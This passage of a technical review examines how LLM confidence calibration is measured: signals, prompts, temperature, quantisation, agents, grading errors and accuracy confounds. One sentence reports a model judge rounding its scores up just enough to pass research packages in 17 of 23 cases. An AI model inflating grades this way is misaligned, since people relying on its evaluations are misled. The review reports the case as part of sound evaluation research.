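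Dai and Wang also tried confidence scales from 0–5 to 0–50 and recommend 0–20. With equal-width bins, that scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins holding equal numbers of answers, ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the gain came from the binning. They also report a better M-ratio, a measure of how efficiently confidence tracks correctness, but they compute both parts of it from the same confidences and outcomes.

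The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which cannot be right. More than half of Gemini's wrong answers had a confidence of 100, and no right answer can rank above those. Given the accuracies and shares the paper reports for each test, the highest possible AUROC is between 0.58 and 0.64. The counts of round numbers don't depend on the AUROC calculation, but the finer comparisons between scales need repeating.

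Unusual ranges did not stop models from favoring round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's confidence scores were multiples of five, although only 20% of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's scores fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 turns a stated 90 into 0.75, whereas on the usual scale of 0 to 100 it would be 0.9.

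### Token probability against verbalised confidence

Earlier comparisons of token probability and verbalised confidence disagree about which is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that one reason is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, which researchers choose differently.

The experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 combinations. For each question, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Each guess, its stated probability and its mark were kept, and the token probability of the same guess was computed in different contexts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

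| Signal | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Verbalised confidence | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two ECE figures for token probability are almost equal, but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. Token probability was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The change in AUROC means that the context also changed the ranking of the answers, which no rescaling could do. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context reversed which signal had the better AUROC by more than sampling error could explain. There were also eight such reversals for ECE.

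Most of the effect came from the instruction. When the prompt contained only the question, verbalised confidence had an AUROC about 0.15 higher than token probability. When the prompt also requested only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, token probability scored 0.02 higher. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable regardless of the model's confidence in the fact. In a multiple-choice format, where the prompt already asks for a single letter, the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043 and never changed which measure scored higher.

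Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. If a system uses token probability to decide whether to release its own answer, they recommend measuring that probability in the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold set in one context does not carry over to another, because average confidence can change from 0.15 to 0.73.

Verbalised confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, replacing a correct name with the dataset's standard form of that name raised stated confidence by an average of 0.114. Correct answers received only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones.

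### Self-consistency, and different signals with the same name

Self-consistency can also overstate or understate confidence, depending on the model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that judge other models' responses. Verbalised confidence was generally too high. Confidence based on agreement between repeated samples was too high for the Llama family but too low for Qwen 32B. In the Sem-ECE study, which signal had the lower ECE also depended on the model.

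Papers also use the same name for different quantities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" is computed from the confidence the model writes, not from the probability of its answer. When the model starts to write a confidence such as "0.8", the method averages the ten possible digits after the point, weighted by their probabilities. The paper uses "self-consistency" for the average verbalised confidence of the samples that agree with the majority. If three of four samples agree and state 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.8, while the usual measure, the share of agreeing samples, gives 0.75.

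In the paper, calibration training improved both of these signals as well as verbalised confidence. On questions unlike the training data, for example, the ECE of the self-consistency signal fell from 0.305 to 0.182. All three signals start from a stated confidence, so these results provide little evidence about confidence measured by the probability of the answer or the share of agreeing samples.

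*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* is an example of precise reporting. It prints its prompts in full and states that P(True) is the probability of "A", taken from the 20 most likely tokens without rescaling. If a model gives "A" 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the confidence is therefore 0.6, whereas rescaling the two options to sum to 1 would make it 0.75.

### Prompt wording

Small changes in how a prompt asks for confidence often have little effect. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of one prompt and also varied the confidence format, and the calibration metrics for stated confidence barely changed. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries, and the confidences from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Correlation doesn't measure differences in level, though. If one wording added 0.1 to every confidence, the correlation would be 1 but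 the calibration would differ.

Larger changes to the prompt affect verbalised confidence more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored how stable this confidence was when prompts changed, with higher scores meaning more stable. The average score was 0.986 when the prompt asking for the answer changed and 0.913 when the prompt asking for the confidence changed. Switching to verbal expressions changed the stated confidence more than altering the numerical scale or individual words did. Confidence was least stable in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

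These results are compatible with those of Kim and Kang. Paraphrases keep the task the same, while a request for a short guess changes the kind of reply the model is likely to give.

### Temperature

Of the three signals, self-consistency depends most directly on temperature. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 for one model. Up to about 1.6, the accuracy of single answers stayed near 37% and the average stated confidence near 50%. Self-consistency fell steadily from 66% at the lowest temperature, far above accuracy, to 30% at the highest, slightly below accuracy, which had dropped to 33%. A provider could bring average self-consistency close to accuracy just by choosing the temperature.

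In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the models' ECE was highest at temperature 0 and, for most of them, lowest at about 0.7. At temperature 0, repeated samples are nearly identical, so agreement is close to 100% regardless of accuracy.

Temperature has less effect on verbalised confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence with a model's expected accuracy on each question, averaged over many possible answers, and found that its results for verbalised confidence hardly depended on temperature. Confidences also still clumped at temperature 1 in Dai and Wang's test, where 88% of GPT-5.2's were multiples of five.

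*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) is the largest test of token probability, covering four open models, 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures. Accuracy fell as temperature rose. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, token probability in three of the models remained about equally informative about which answers were right. In the fourth, a base version of Llama 3, it became more informative.

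Few studies repeat all their experiments at several temperatures, partly because of the computation required. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) sampled answers at only one temperature because each additional temperature would have required generating another 685,000 answers.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

A base model becomes an assistant through *instruction tuning*, further training on following requests. Developers usually then run it with a *chat template*, which marks the parts of the text that belong to the user and to the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. These are averages over the six models:

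| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning accounts for most of the increase in ECE. The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but the published numbers fit scoring the top answer alone, so anyone who followed the description would get different figures. For instance, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.416, but an average over all four options could not exceed 0.36 at that accuracy.

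A second experiment kept the answer fixed and changed only who appeared to have given it. Presenting the answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised average confidence by 0.158 under P(True), by 0.181 for stated percentages and by 0.268 on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this lowered the ECE.

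The shift in confidence is well supported, but the benefit is less certain. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its ECE here. The paper reports no AUROC, which would show whether the new framing also helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Quantisation

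*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so it needs less memory. Providers may test a model at full precision but serve a quantised version.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured how compression affected the calibration of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Compressing the model from 16 bits to 4 left its average confidence at 0.68 but lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.35, so ECE rose from 0.182 to 0.332. Averaging the model's probabilities over four orderings of the options reduced ECE to 0.032 at 16 bits and 0.087 at 4 bits, so the order of the options mattered as much as the compression.

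*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization usually changed average confidence little, though some drops were larger, such as 13% for a 4-bit LLaMA-2-7B on one dataset. Stable average confidence does not mean that calibration is stable, as the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model show.

An operator can compensate by recalibrating the threshold on the compressed model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and kept the error rate on answered questions below the 10% target in every case. Compression affected the share of questions the models answered more than it affected the error rate.

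The evidence on how compression affects ranking is more limited, and part of it relied on the M-ratio. Cacioli used that measure in an early version of the temperature study but later replaced it, because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions do not offer. M-ratio comparisons between compressed and uncompressed models on such questions are unsupported for the same reason. In the revised paper, Cacioli claims that quantisation preserves the relation between the order of confidences and accuracy, but all four models ran in a 5-bit format, with no uncompressed model for comparison.

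### Agents that act over many steps

An agent may search and read results more than once before it answers. Its confidence can refer to the next step, one tool call or the whole task, and each must be compared with a different outcome. Checking confidence in the whole task requires only the final result, but checking confidence in a step requires a grade for that step, which is often unavailable.

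Calibration at one level, such as individual steps, does not imply calibration at another, such as the whole task. Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in agents, give an example of a task with two steps that both succeed if the same fair coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives a confidence of 0.25 for the task, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, 0.5 is still calibrated for each step, but the task never succeeds.

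In one proposed protocol, an agent forecasts at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, and each forecast is compared with the final result. The protocol's *trajectory-checkpoint ECE* puts the forecasts from all steps into ordinary confidence bins. Because early and late errors can cancel in this total, the protocol also reports the gap between average forecast and success rate at each stage. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, since all forecasts in one run share an outcome. It also compares the agent with a baseline that uses only the current step number.

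The experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The limit was six steps on HotpotQA and 50 on ALFWorld. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and test | Success rate | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
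| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Overconfidence grew towards the end in all four cases, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. One reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failures, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough. For Qwen2.5-32B, the total of 0.125 does not show the change of direction. Recalibrating all its forecasts together reduced the total to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

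On ALFWorld, the step number alone gave better calibration, Brier scores and AUROC than either agent's stated forecast. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, worse than chance. After recalibration, their calibration error was 0.000 because the correction had made them nearly constant. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did but were much worse calibrated. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number provided little information.

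The direction of the error can depend on whether confidence is measured for each step or for the whole task. In the last ten steps of the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 0.31 about its individual steps and overconfident by 0.42 about the task.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) computes an agent's confidence from token probabilities across the whole run instead of the last action alone. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tool type affects calibration and that web search made agents overconfident. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on the outcomes of whole tasks, which reduced ECE on ALFWorld from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is what an operator needs when deciding whether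 to interrupt a run.

### What a reproducible figure has to state

Kim and Kang end with a checklist for comparing token probability with verbalised confidence. With the other experiments added, a figure is reproducible only if the report gives:

- the full prompts for the answer and for the confidence, including the chat template and whether the answer appears as the model's own;
- the formula for the signal, with the text before the answer and the way of combining tokens for token probability, the scale for verbalised confidence, or the number of samples and the grouping rule for self-consistency;
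- the exact model version, its numerical precision and the temperature;
- the binning rule, including where boundary values go, and a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE;
- for an agent, the unit, the outcome, the steps at which it gave forecasts and the results at each stage.

Even a full description of how confidence was obtained does not show which signal is the model's "real" confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where verbalised confidence was near chance. The activations therefore contain information that the stated number lacks. But the classifiers learned from answers marked correct or incorrect, so they may extract information that the model itself does not use.

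Marked answers can show which confidence signal works best for a given purpose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users rely on the confidence a model expresses in its text, whereas a selective-prediction system can use token probabilities. A low ECE for token probabilities is therefore not evidence that users can trust a "90%" in the reply.

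## Experiments that change how answers are marked correct

Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC all compare a model's confidence in its answers with whether those answers were marked correct, so grading mistakes can distort them. A correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers keep the answers and confidences fixed and change only the marking.

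Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. A program compared each answer with the list, and the researchers then read every answer it had marked wrong. Four of the 14 DeepSeek answers marked wrong were correct, as were three of Sonnet's 12. The program had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and one reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. The researchers also dropped a question whose answer is disputed. After these changes, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet, and both models looked better calibrated. The researchers checked only answers marked wrong, so they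 could not find wrong answers that the program had accepted.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but the grader still has to find the chosen letter in the reply. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned in the reply. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took one of those options as the answer. On one test, this error gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used a rule that marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. Models that reasoned first usually began with a word such as "The" or "Let" and ended in prose, so the rule could reject right answers.

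### Random marking errors

Suppose a grader gives the wrong mark with probability p, regardless of the answer or its confidence. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC by considering one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Let A be the true AUROC, and suppose right and wrong answers are equally common.

- With probability (1 − p)², both marks are correct. The answer marked right then has the higher confidence with probability A.
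- With probability p², both marks are wrong. The pair is reversed, so the probability is 1 − A.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), one mark is wrong. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, so the probability is 1/2.

Adding the three cases gives

$$\text{observed AUROC}=(1-p)^2A+p^2(1-A)+p(1-p)=A(1-2p)+p$$

At p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the signals' order does not change on a large sample.

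Most models are not right exactly half the time. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a formula that also covers unequal numbers. If a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{observed AUROC}=\tfrac12+(a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

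Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader's error rate is again p = 0.1. The grader rejects 90 of the right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong ones, so half the answers marked wrong are right. This lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured 0.65. With the same grader, a model with 50% accuracy and the same true AUROC would score 0.74, so the more accurate model would appear to rank its answers worse.

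Random grading errors affect calibration too. If a model is correct 90% of the time at 0.9 confidence, this grader marks only 82% of those answers correct, which creates an apparent calibration gap of 0.08. Labelling more answers with the same grader does not reduce that gap.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Marking errors do more damage when they are related to the confidence signal, because they can then change which signal looks best. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and a signal that gives short answers more confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader rejects 20 of the 30 long right answers and makes no other mistakes, the signal's measured AUROC rises to about 0.71.

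| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 30 | 20 |
| Long answers | 10 | 40 |

With these marks, the useless length signal has an AUROC of 0.71. A useful signal that is unrelated to length drops from its true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.70, slightly below the length signal.

Santilli and colleagues found this kind of distortion in common evaluation methods. Many graders score how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. *ROUGE-L F1*, for example, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, counting only words in the same order. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches. Several papers use a pass mark of 0.5, so they would mark this correct answer wrong. Sequence probability,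 a common confidence signal, also falls as answers get longer. Part of the agreement between this signal and the grades therefore comes from the effect of answer length on both.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders, four models and four question sets. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Answer length alone did well under graders that measure word overlap or compare numerical representations of meaning, but it came last when language models graded the answers.

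The best ROUGE-L F1 threshold for marking an answer correct varied between question sets, and a bad threshold could give nearly every answer the same mark. A variant that counts only the share of reference words found in the answer does not penalise long answers, but it gives full credit to an answer that lists several candidates, as long as one is right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem in research on detecting false statements by language models. All the detection methods it tested performed much worse when a model judge, checked against human judgements, replaced overlap scores.

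### Choosing the grader that flatters a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how far a researcher could exploit these differences. For each of 14 uncertainty measures, they searched for the grader and settings that made it look best, then counted how often the measure ranked in the top three across combinations of model and question set. The reference figure uses an average over several model judges.

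| Uncertainty measure | Top-three share, reference | Top-three share, most flattering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |

Thirteen of the 14 measures gained from the choice of grader. Token perplexity went from rarely ranking among the best measures to doing so almost half the time, although the answers and uncertainty scores had not changed. The experiment shows that a paper with one grader leaves room to choose the grader that favors a particular measure, but it does not show that any researcher has done this.

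Some of the disagreement came from how the standard implementations of ROUGE-2 and BLEU score short text. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. The implementations return zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most references in these question sets have only one or two words, so even a perfect one-word answer fails under both metrics.

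### The case for model judges, and its limits

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as graders. Four people marked each of 450 answers, and the language models agreed with them more closely than the other graders did. The language models' marks also did not depend on answer length.

This is good evidence against overlap scores, but weaker evidence that a judge grades all models' answers equally well. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is from the same family, so the human check could not show whether the judge made more mistakes on other models' answers. The annotators also had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so they would have accepted the mistake about Jimmy Connors.

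Other studies found errors by judges that looked reliable. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about 20 people, then had Sonnet check the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article. The researchers read those 20 and changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". Their reported AUROC of 0.884 for the claims is therefore based on only five false ones.

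Two studies of judging research are less directly comparable, because judging research involves more discretion than marking a quiz answer. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model reviewed 23 packages of research material and in 17 cases rounded its average score up just enough to reach the pass mark. The paper suggests that models should list the faults they find and that the grade should be computed from these by a fixed rule. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) had two versions of Claude Sonnet judge peer reviews. Their agreement was 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A provider that updates its judge may therefore change its published figures without changing the model under test.

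A judge can also make the same mistakes as the confidence signal it is used to evaluate. If one model both marks the answers and supplies P(True), it may mark a wrong answer correct and also give it a high P(True), which makes its confidence look justified. Santilli and colleagues warn of this but expect the effect to be limited because judges make few errors.

### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose marking answers with several judges and averaging the results. They varied the judge model, its prompt and its temperature, and took repeated samples. They computed the AUROC of an uncertainty measure for each set of marks, then averaged the AUROCs. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the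 marking for the study cost about $40.

Averaging the judges' AUROCs makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias towards 0.5. If every judge makes random errors at a rate of 0.1, each AUROC is expected to fall from 0.80 to 0.74 on balanced data, and so is their average. Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing the AUROC would reduce the effect of random errors more. With three independent judges, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of answers, and the AUROC would be 0.78. Real judges are not independent, because they read the same reference answer and may have learned the same misconceptions. Neither method removes the errors they share.

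Disagreement between judges is useful for finding bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One asked who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Another asked for an actor named Sutherland, but its accepted answers included names for the Scottish county. This method would miss a question with a wrong reference answer if every judge followed the reference.

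For some tasks, a program can check the answer exactly, for example by running tests on code or checking that a text meets stated constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues used such tasks to test the judges. On one set of constrained writing tasks, only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the uncertainty measures even roughly as the exact check did. Under the original prompt, judges checked whether an answer meant the same as the reference, which is the wrong test when many different texts satisfy the constraints.

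### How one study's main result changed

Cacioli's work on token probability shows what can happen when a grader's error rate differs between models. The first paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), tested three open models at seven temperatures. An automatic scorer marked an answer right if it exactly or closely matched an entry in a list of accepted answers. A human check of 1,200 marks found wrong answers marked right at a rate of 1.3% and right answers marked wrong at a rate of 30.1%. Of the right answers marked wrong, 57% were due to incomplete lists and 32% to long-winded answers.

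The paper reported these rates only for all models together. It argued that the errors did not affect the order of conditions, because a model gives the same verbose answers at every temperature. This reasoning supports comparisons between temperatures for one model, but it does not apply to comparisons between models.

Cacioli then made such a comparison in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, with the same scorer and a fourth model, Gemma 2. The paper's second version measured normalised metacognitive information, which is how much of the uncertainty about correctness a model's confidence removes. Less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence, in the same order on both question sets, but this pattern was later found to be largely the result of a marking error. Cacioli had offered the plausible explanation that an accurate model's remaining errors are near misses, which are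 harder to detect.

In the third version, from July 2026, Cacioli broke down the 1,200 human judgements by model. The original scorer had marked 53% of one model's right answers wrong, and 26% of another's. Cacioli re-marked all the data with a scorer that also accepts longer replies that contain an accepted answer. The table shows the results on TriviaQA at temperature 1, where rank 1 means the most informative confidence.

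| Model | Accuracy, old marks | Accuracy, new marks | Rank, old marks | Rank, new marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 4 | 4 |

Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, while the other models' accuracy rose by 2.7 to 5.0. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness, which had been −1.00 on both question sets, became −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. A correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence with four models, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

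The scoring errors had also made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was. In the four subject areas that both versions list, its score fell by 37% to 48% after the correction. Random errors would have made confidence look less informative by weakening the link between confidence and correctness, so the right answers that the scorer rejected must have tended to have low confidence.

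Several other findings survived:

- Gemma 2 still had the least informative confidence on both question sets, and the best model's score was still about twice as high as Gemma's on TriviaQA.
- Temperature still had little effect on informativeness in three of the four models.
- Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Before the correction, this had been true of only three.
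- The models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about. The two rankings now matched exactly, whereas their correlation had been 0.80. Llama 3 base gained 26.3 points and Gemma 2 gained 17.4.

The temperature result fits the argument in Cacioli's first paper that errors which stay roughly constant for one model do less harm when that model is compared with itself.

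The new scorer also makes mistakes. In a blinded human check of another 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it had rejected were right. This rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli estimates that the correction closed about half the gap to human marking and warns against relying on small differences between models. Accepting any reply that contains the right answer could also favour models that mention several possible answers, so an auditor would need to check the accepted answers too.

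### What an audit should do about marking

An audit should include a human-checked sample for each model, because a pooled error rate can hide differences between models, such as 53% versus 26%. The sample should include answers marked right and answers marked wrong. Checkers should not see the confidence, the automatic mark or the model's name, and they should be allowed to reject a faulty reference answer.

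The auditor can then report two error rates for each model: m, the share of right answers marked wrong, and f, the share of wrong answers marked right. These give an estimate of the true accuracy:

$$\text{true accuracy}=\frac{\text{observed accuracy}-f}{1-m-f}$$

Suppose a model gives a set of answers 0.8 confidence and a grader marks 62% of them right. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers (m = 0.20) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), the estimated accuracy is (0.62 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.02), or about 0.77. The calibration gap is then about 0.03 instead of the apparent 0.18. This calculation needs the grader's error rates at that confidence level, because overall rates will give the wrong correction if the grader rejects low-confidence right answers more often than high-confidence ones. Estimating an m of about 0.20 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 right answers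 per model, or per confidence level if the rates differ.

The audit should also report the main results under several graders, with the chosen grader and any pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results. It should include answer length as a baseline signal, because a high AUROC for length under one grader but not another suggests that the first grader penalises long answers.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) shows how a human check can change the strength of a conclusion without reversing it. It compared automatic and human marks on 90 responses from each of four training methods. On one measure of reasoning, the automatic marks were 2.2 percentage points higher than the human marks (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6). The human marks still supported an improvement over one rival method but left the comparison with another uncertain.

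People also make mistakes when marking answers. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, five people independently marked 600 items, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them. An auditor should therefore have more than one person mark at least part of the sample and report how often they disagree. If that disagreement could explain the difference between two models, the human check can't be used to decide which is better.

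## Comparisons between models of different accuracy

Even with error-free grading, two models' calibration scores may not be comparable, because an evaluator scores each model on its own answers. If one model answers "Paris" and another answers "Lyon" to the same question, their confidences are forecasts of different events.

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95. One is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05 and its Brier score is about 0.09. The other is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.35 and its Brier score is about 0.36. Because the models assign confidence in the same way, the differences in both metrics come entirely from accuracy.

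Both ECE figures are correct, since someone who relies on the stated 95% will be off by 5 percentage points with one model and by 35 with the other. But they do not show that the more accurate model is better at judging its own answers. The effect of accuracy on a calibration score, apart from how the model assigns confidence, is called the *accuracy confound*. It affects any ranking of models by ECE or Brier score, including those on public leaderboards.

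The confound doesn't require constant confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* considers two models with the same spread of confidences on their right answers, averaging μ₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, averaging μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs differ by

$$(a_B-a_A)(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their accuracies. With average confidences of 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers ECE by 0.18.

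### Three ways to control for accuracy

The same paper looked for this effect in eight pairs of open model configurations. Three pairs matched a small model with a larger one from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). Each of the other five compared a single Qwen3 or GPT-OSS model at two different levels of step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from two factual datasets (TriviaQA and FreshQA), two difficult multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro) and the reasoning part of LiveBench.

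Across the resulting 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Models with a larger advantage in accuracy tended to have a larger advantage in calibration. The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent, although some GPT-OSS configurations appear in two pairs.

The paper then proposes *ACE*, short for accuracy-controlled evaluation, which consists of three methods:

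- *Instance-aligned* calibration keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two have equal accuracy on what remains. In the median comparison, 78% of the questions remained.
- *Distribution-aligned* calibration keeps every answer but changes the weights. The more accurate model's wrong answers count for more and its right answers for less, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
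- *Candidate-aligned* calibration pools the two models' answers to each question. Each model then gives a confidence for every answer in the pool, including the other model's.

The methods can disagree. The table shows their results for verbalised confidence on TriviaQA.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| ECE, instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
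| ECE, distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| ECE, candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model looks better calibrated than the smaller one on ordinary ECE and when both models score the same answers. It looks worse after reweighting, and the two are nearly equal on questions where both models had the same outcome.

The paper uses the term *ranking reversal* for cases where one of the methods favours a different model from the ordinary score. Across three confidence signals (verbalised confidence, P(True) and self-consistency), two metrics and three methods, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) produced a reversal. Some of these were close calls. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, 122 of the reversals persisted in at least 95% of the redraws. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

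A stricter count included only reversals in which the ordinary gap and the adjusted gap were both clearly different from zero, in opposite directions. By this count, at least one method reversed the ECE ranking in 26% of the 120 combinations of signal, pair and dataset, and the Brier ranking in 38%. The choice of method therefore often changes which model looks better calibrated, but these results do not show whether the adjusted ranking is fairer.

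### What the adjustment does to a calibrated model

One way to test a correction is to apply it to a model whose calibration error is known. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. To bring its accuracy down to 60%, distribution alignment gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The confidence is still 0.9, so the adjustment alone raises the ECE from 0 to 0.3.

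The stronger model is right 90% of the time, while a weaker model always gives a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. If the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is, both are right on 60% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%. These are the instance-aligned questions, and each model's accuracy on them is 6/7, or 0.86.

| | Always 0.9, right 90% | Always 0.6, right 60% |
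|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, instance-aligned | 0.04 | 0.26 |
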